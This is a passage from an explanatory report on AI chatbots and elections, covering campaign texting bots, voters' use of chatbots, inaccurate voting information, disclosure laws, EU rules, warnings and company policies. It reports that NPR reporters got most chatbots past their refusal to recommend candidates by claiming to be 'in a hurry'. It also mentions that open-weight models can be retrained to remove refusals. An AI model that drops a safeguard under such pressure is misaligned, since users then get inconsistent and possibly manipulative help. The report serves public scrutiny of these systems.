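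This estimate could be too low, because texting in the final week would leave less time for the effect to fade, and voters may be easier to persuade in a race they know little about. But even with no fading and the larger effect on voting intention from the Canadian election experiment, a million texts would change only about 420 voting intentions, or 0.04%. The estimate could also be too high, because the people who reply may mostly be supporters or people who want to complain, and a campaign would gain few votes from either group. The calculation also leaves out turnout. Since AI conversations have persuaded people to sign petitions mainly when they already supported the cause, a campaign might gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote.

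### Voters who ask a chatbot

Chatbots that people already use don't have this exposure problem. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is about a fifth of adults, though the question covered information of every kind. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. Many more voters were likely to see AI summaries in Google's search results without looking for them.

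Anthropic's figure seems much lower, but it is a share of conversations rather than of people. In one week of September, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. If 15% of users asked such a question once a year and everyone had 500 conversations a year, the share would be only 0.03%. Anthropic's figure also excludes questions about registration deadlines or a candidate's record.

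In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they used chatbots for races that local newspapers barely cover. One of them, Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. When it found little about one Senate candidate's views on immigration, it said it had not assumed she held the usual Democratic ones.

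Johnson also called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports the user's existing leanings, so that people become more confident without learning much. The experiments on flattery gave this worry only mixed support, and one voter's experience is too little evidence to settle the question.

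Chatbots give some users a voting recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, asked Claude how to vote strategically for mayor to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. The top two candidates advanced to the general election, so the best way to keep Pratt out of it was to vote for whichever of the two women was in greater danger of finishing behind him. The advice therefore depended on Claude judging correctly which woman that was. Bass and Raman both advanced, though Taylor's vote didn't decide the result.

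NPR tested five chatbots on races in New York, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but the reporters got round most of the refusals by saying they were "in a hurry". ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI then gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Gemini gave none, and no chatbot gave the independent a list.

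A list that matches candidates to a voter's stated priorities does much the same as a printed voter guide, so it is not necessarily manipulation. The inconsistency is more troubling. If a chatbot drops its rule when a user gets impatient, people get different help depending on how they ask. The voter without a party got the least advice, though that voter probably had the most use for it.

OpenAI replied that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude had framed its lists as responses to the user's criteria, and that the company had recently updated Claude's default instructions on requests for voting advice. Meta and Microsoft gave general statements about safety and improvements, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, didn't respond.

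### Wrong deadlines and missing answers

Errors about the voting process could do more direct harm than a recommendation, because someone who turns up on the wrong day loses their vote. The largest evaluation is by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), whose founder describes the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Researchers put common search queries about 63 close races to seven AI products and collected 151,872 answers.

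In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

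Anthropic objected that IFPG did part of its research through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared those answers with ones from the Claude website and found them similar. An outside check of that comparison would help show whether the objection could explain some of Claude's poor result. The objection would not explain the errors by other companies' products.

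Chatbots gave Spanish speakers less help than English speakers. For the same voting questions, 32% of the Spanish responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English. An accuracy score would not show this failure of equal voice, because it doesn't count unanswered questions as wrong.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported on another study, in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure can't be compared directly with IFPG's 13.9%, which doesn't count answers that were only incomplete. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had improved somewhat but still connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time.

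Chatbots' answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers are studying this. They said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but one of them, Adam Berinsky, warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

IFPG collected its October answers before election day and planned to include questions about the results and any legal disputes in its final report. Its interim study and NPR's test examined only the chatbots' answers, so they can't show how many people missed a deadline or changed their vote as a result.

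Chatbots can do better with reliable material. During the 2024 election, a Stanford team built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopaedia of American politics, and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the guide said they were more likely to vote, felt less hostile to the other party and chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences than the control group did. These outcomes are self-reported, but the comparison was fair to the alternatives because the control group could use whatever source of information it preferred.

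### Who gains influence

AI could make campaigns more equal because small ones can now afford conversations with voters. A candidate such as Parsi, or a local group with no money for canvassers, can answer thousands of people for a few cents each. Persuasive AI is also widely available, since even small open models can be trained to persuade.

But AI lowers the cost of holding a conversation much more than the cost of finding people willing to have one. If advertising makes up nearly all of the $3.68 per conversation, a rich campaign can still buy far more conversations than a poor one. AI helps small campaigns most where they already have an audience, such as a membership list or a neighbourhood association whose members will reply.

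*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises a different worry, that political contests could depend on who has the most powerful AI. The evidence so far suggests a smaller advantage. In the first of the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, the four chatbots differed by at most 3.6 percentage points on the tuition policy. Companies could create a bigger gap by refusing to let their models argue for some causes, but in that experiment the models accepted every assignment to argue for lower tuition fees for undocumented students or against a higher minimum wage.

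The companies have more influence over the chatbots that voters consult on their own. Their default instructions determine when a chatbot refuses, and their search systems determine which sources it reads. Over the whole IFPG study, the AI products cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites. In October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media, because they had sharply cut back on citing it. The shift may have been an improvement, but it shows how a few companies can change what many voters read just before an election, whether or not they mean to favour anyone.

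Campaigns are also learning to influence chatbots' answers. The progressive group Run for Something built a tool to check chatbots' answers about its roughly 400 endorsed candidates, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on the Georgia Senate race, which found that chatbots kept citing Democrat Jon Ossoff's website because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled. It also found that Republicans had the advantage in chatbots' answers about the economy.

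A clear website costs little to write, so small campaigns can compete this way, and voters benefit if candidates explain their policies better. But campaign websites made up only 4.6% of citations in the IFPG study, compared with 17% for local and regional news, which gives campaigns a reason to imitate local newspapers. Bot Mutiny has covered sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic House candidates, and ChatGPT had cited some of these sites. A voter who asks a chatbot a neutral question may therefore receive a campaign's message without knowing its source.

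### If both sides use AI

The side that adopts the technology first may benefit for a while. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI texting faster than Democrats. Wilson said this was because disputes over AI's effects on the environment and unions make the technology more awkward for Democrats.

If two equally effective campaigns reached the same voters, their effects on the result would largely cancel out. In the invented campaign above, an opponent who also sent a million texts would win back about 30 votes, and the two would have spent a total of $60,000 without changing the result. But neither could stop without giving the other a small advantage.

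Voters might still gain from talking to two opposing bots, because each could give reasons the other leaves out. Each campaign would also have a motive to have its bot point out the other's errors. But this only works if the same people talk to both bots. If Democrats reply mostly to Democratic texts and Republicans to Republican ones, each group hears more of its own side, and the parties could move further apart while the average opinion stays the same. Lin and colleagues assigned each voter to only one candidate's chatbot, so their experiments can't show which outcome would occur.

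More texting could also use up the attention it depends on. Suppose both campaigns double the number of texts they send, and irritated voters become half as likely to reply. Each campaign then has as many conversations as before but pays twice as much. Voters like Party would receive ten messages a day instead of five, and small campaigns would suffer most because they are the least able to pay for the extra texts.

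## Safeguards that have been enacted, adopted or tested

Lawmakers have mostly responded to political chatbots by requiring disclosure that a bot is writing, but a short warning about the chatbot's purpose seems to protect people better. AI companies set their own rules on campaigning, and public bodies that use AI to consult citizens have few standards to follow.

### Disclosure laws in three American states

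Disclosure laws aim to stop bots from passing as people. A voter who gets a text about a Senate race may assume a volunteer typed it. NPR reported in July 2026 that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, but both laws are worded more narrowly than that.

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires a prominent notice on political content that uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". It exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text, so a bot that only sends text messages apparently doesn't need the notice. The bill passed both chambers with no votes against it and took effect on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

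California's 2018 law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using an undisclosed bot only if the person using it intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message and influence a vote or a sale. A campaign that hid its bot's identity behind a human name but had it make only accurate claims could argue that it deceived nobody about the content. The conversation would still fail the test of freedom from manipulation.

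The law also covers only "online" communication, which the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines as appearing on a public-facing website or app, so it is doubtful whether a private text message qualifies. Lawmakers were responding to a different problem, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) described as the many automated accounts that had spread fake news stories on social media around the 2016 election.

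A later California bill, AB 410, would have required bots to disclose at first contact that they were bots and to answer truthfully when asked, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025). The state Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that it stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025.

New Jersey's existing law is stricter because it has no test of intent. Anyone who uses an online bot to seek support for a candidate, party or ballot question must disclose it clearly at the outset. But *Definitions relative to use of bots* (New Jersey Legislature, 2023) also limits "online" to public-facing sites and apps.

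A bill introduced in March 2026, A4729, would go further. It would cover any program that simulates human conversation in text or sound and gives voters information about an election or a candidate, according to the law firm O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The disclosure would have to come before the content, and the penalty would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for later ones. It would apply even to school board elections, and to neutral voter guides as well as campaign bots. Legilist's *A 4729* (2026) records no action after 11 May, when the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

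### European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets transparency duties for AI systems that interact directly with people, including chatbots, on public websites and elsewhere. *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Houthoff, notes that the duties apply whether or not the Act classes a system as high-risk. They took effect on 2 August 2026 and are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

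The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election or how people vote, and such a system will need a risk assessment before it goes on the market. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, high-risk systems include a chatbot built for a party to win support for a candidate or policy, and a tool that matches voters with parties. A neutral bot that tells people where and when to vote is not high-risk, nor is software that drafts slogans for party staff to review.

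These high-risk rules don't apply until 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because their makers didn't design them to influence elections. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) examines the Commission's draft guidelines, which exempt chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as clear refusals to give voting advice. A chatbot without them could count as a voter advice tool. EPD wants the final version, due by the end of 2026, to specify which safeguards are sufficient. This could matter a great deal to the big AI companies, because reporters easily got round most of their chatbots' refusals before the midterms.

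The Act has also banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban probably doesn't cover a campaign bot that is open about its purpose and merely argues for one side.

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The European Commission says that labels must show, for example, who paid for an advertisement, what it cost and which audience it targets. A bot label leaves this information out, so Stefanie Party, the Ohio voter who couldn't tell who was behind the texts she received, would learn little from one. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), the rules apply in any medium and wherever the sponsor is based. They should cover a paid invitation to talk to a party's chatbot, but it is less clear how a label would work for every reply in the conversation.

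### What a label achieves

Labels don't seem to make AI messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were, even though most people believed the labels.

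In conversations, too, knowing that the persuader was an AI made little difference to how far it persuaded believers in conspiracy theories, and in Tomaino's experiments it made people easier to persuade. A campaign that identifies its bot as an AI may therefore lose some trust but little persuasive power.

Disclosure is meant to let people consent as well as to make them harder to persuade, which weakens this argument against it. Someone who learns at the start that a bot is writing can leave, ask for a human or disbelieve the bot when it claims to be a nurse. The members of r/ChangeMyView weren't told, so they didn't have that choice. Andrew Zwicker, who sponsored New Jersey's original bot bill, defended it by citing consumers' "right to know" in the New Jersey Assembly Democrats' *"Bot" Measure Would Prohibit Misleading Communication Involving Purchases, Elections*.

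### A warning before the conversation

Unlike a label that identifies a message's author, a warning can give people a reason to doubt the argument. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

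Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to an LLM instructed to change their opinion. The researchers randomly chose who would see a warning beforehand. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for.

| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in opinion change (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, GPT-4.1 (1,992 people) | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
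| Fifteen political issues, Grok 4.5 (1,216 people) | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Same experiment | General, plus the AI's assigned side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable extra benefit. A chatbot company could therefore show a general warning without knowing what a particular customer has told the model to argue.

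The 48% figure is less solid than its range suggests, because it depends on the method of averaging. It is the average of the percentage reductions in 32 comparisons. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.06, while opinion in the control groups moved by 8.42 points on average. Dividing 2.06 by 8.42 gives about 24%. The two methods weight the comparisons differently, so their results can differ.

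The 8.42 points also include changes that persuasion didn't cause. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway. Because the AI argued against each person's starting opinion unless it was near the middle of the scale, those milder answers would count as persuasion. A warning wouldn't prevent them, so the warning may have blocked a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures imply.

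Orchinik and Rand leave to future work whether the warning also made accurate arguments less persuasive. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero, so people don't seem to have become more suspicious of AI. But someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument because it follows a warning. In the housing experiment, the AI used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. A discerning reader would presumably discount the emotional appeals more, but the researchers found no significant variation in the warning's effect across their comparisons, though they may have had too little data to detect it.

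In the *Just the Facts* study of conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect little, if at all, which is somewhat reassuring. Perhaps people who know a persuader's motive still accept a specific answer to a factual question. But Orchinik and Rand's warning was different because it mentioned inaccuracy and manipulation, so this result can't show that good evidence would stay as persuasive under their warning.

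Both warning experiments measured opinions right after the conversation, before participants could get used to the warning. People who see the same warning every day may stop reading it, as they do with cookie banners.

### Company rules

AI companies can prohibit customers from using their models for campaigning, and their policies have differed. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Google's policy of December 2024 had no general ban on campaigning, but it prohibited deceptive impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes and passing off AI-written content as human work to deceive.

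A complete ban is easy to state, but it also stops a council candidate from getting help with an honest leaflet. The narrower rules allow that help, but the company has to judge what counts as deception or targeting.

Companies don't seem to have built these restrictions firmly into their models. In the first of the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models never refused to argue for a policy. This doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, because the experiment was research rather than campaigning. But a model that argues for a policy whenever a researcher asks will probably do the same for a campaign, unless the company notices how the campaign is using its account.

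Some companies also test whether their chatbots treat political sides alike. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave models pairs of requests that differed only in political side, then had an AI grader judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions, some worded with a slant, and looked for signs of bias such as one-sided coverage or the chatbot presenting a political opinion as its own.

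Such tests are useful to voters who consult a chatbot themselves. They matter much less for campaign bots, because a model that can argue equally well for both sides will still argue for only one side when a campaign uses it. The companies also chose the questions and the standard of fairness, and outside testers might choose others.

These rules have little force once people can download a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model then runs on the user's own computer, where the developer can't read the conversations or close the account, and the user can retrain it to remove its refusals. A licence can forbid campaigning, but the developer can enforce it only after discovering a breach. The large British experiments found that even small open models can be persuasive enough for campaigning.

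### Accuracy, length and monitoring

Researchers have tested instructing GPT-4o to be accurate, which made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but only slightly worse at debunking them. If the law required accuracy, someone would have to decide which claims are false, including on disputed subjects. Such a law would also do little to stop a campaign that misleads people with true but selective facts.

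A duty limited to voting procedures would be easier to apply, since election offices publish the correct dates and places. It would also address the wrong deadlines that chatbots have given voters. But a company that faced a fine for each mistake might make its chatbot refuse questions about voting procedures, adding to those that already go unanswered, especially in Spanish.

In one experiment, limiting an AI's messages to human length and speed made it no more persuasive than coached debaters. None of the laws described here includes such a limit. It would also slow down a chatbot explaining a complicated ballot measure to someone who had asked for the details.

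Researchers have also only begun to compare chatbots' influence with that of deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues used DeliberationBench to make this comparison for six models, but regular monitoring would require new polls as issues change and new tests as companies update their models. Such monitoring would also miss campaign bots unless their operators let researchers test them.

### Free-speech objections

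A rule about political bots restricts the people who use them and can also affect people who don't. Under the first draft of California's bot law, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), platforms would have had to let users report suspected bots, to respond quickly and to send regular reports to the Attorney General. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could use user reports to silence real opponents, who might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human.

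Lawmakers dropped those duties, and the law firm Perkins Coie notes that the final law doesn't apply to service providers such as web hosts. This protects anonymous speakers, but it also means the law doesn't require platforms to look for bots.

Bortoletto (2025) reports that online platforms and political actors expect the European advertising rules to greatly reduce public debate. Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. That makes it harder for a new party without a following to reach voters, and removes one way for campaigns to recruit people to a chatbot. It is uncertain how much voters lose, since Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on political knowledge when they removed such advertisements from American users' feeds.

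Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to defend against such objections, because voters still receive the whole message and can judge it for themselves. A word limit would suppress true statements along with false ones. Compulsory warnings fall in between. A law requiring a campaign to warn voters that its own bot might manipulate them would force the campaign to undermine its case, even if everything the bot wrote was accurate. The campaign wouldn't have to do this if an election office or the chatbot company gave the warning instead.

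### Standards for public deliberation platforms

Public bodies that use AI to consult citizens usually aren't trying to persuade anyone, so the main dangers are different. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, Weinberg (2026) gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which only 200 describe how it would affect a particular immigrant neighbourhood. AI software might fold those 200 into a general category such as "community impact" or leave them out. A summary could represent the other 98% of comments perfectly and still omit all of them.

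Weinberg recommends that independent testers check whether AI summaries preserve rare and dissenting views about as well as human summaries do. A tool that failed would be barred from public use. This standard is clear for a few hundred comments, because people can summarise them all for comparison. For 50,000 comments, testers would have to rely on samples, or add known minority views and check whether the summary includes them. They would also need to decide how much space a rare view deserves, a question that also arose with the Habermas Machine's revised statements.

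Weinberg also wants governments and foundations to pay for open-source platforms, so that outsiders can inspect the code and a vendor can't change the terms or shut the service down. Polis, an open-source tool that groups participants by their opinions, is a partial model. In Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations, participants could watch the groups form as people responded. But outsiders learn less from open code when the platform uses a company's language model to summarise comments. The code doesn't show why the model left something out, so auditors would still have to test the summaries.

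Participants could do some of the checking. Weinberg proposes showing them how the software categorised their contributions and letting them correct the summary before officials receive it. This would give people a remedy that the state disclosure laws don't offer, but only if they used it, and few people on Habermolt revised what their AI agents had written. Organisers might get more corrections by setting aside time for review during the consultation, or by asking a random group of participants to do the review.

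These are still proposals. Weinberg finds no established international standard or certification for AI in public deliberation, and argues that the tools already exist and the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. That is too optimistic about the tools, given how vague some AI-written group statements have been. But the institutional problem is real, because a city that can't evaluate the software has to rely on the vendor's account of it. Weinberg says public bodies often waive their right to audit such systems or use it badly. To fix this, they would need to hire staff who understand AI and make a proper audit a condition of renewing the contract, though public-sector pay and hiring rules make such people hard to recruit.
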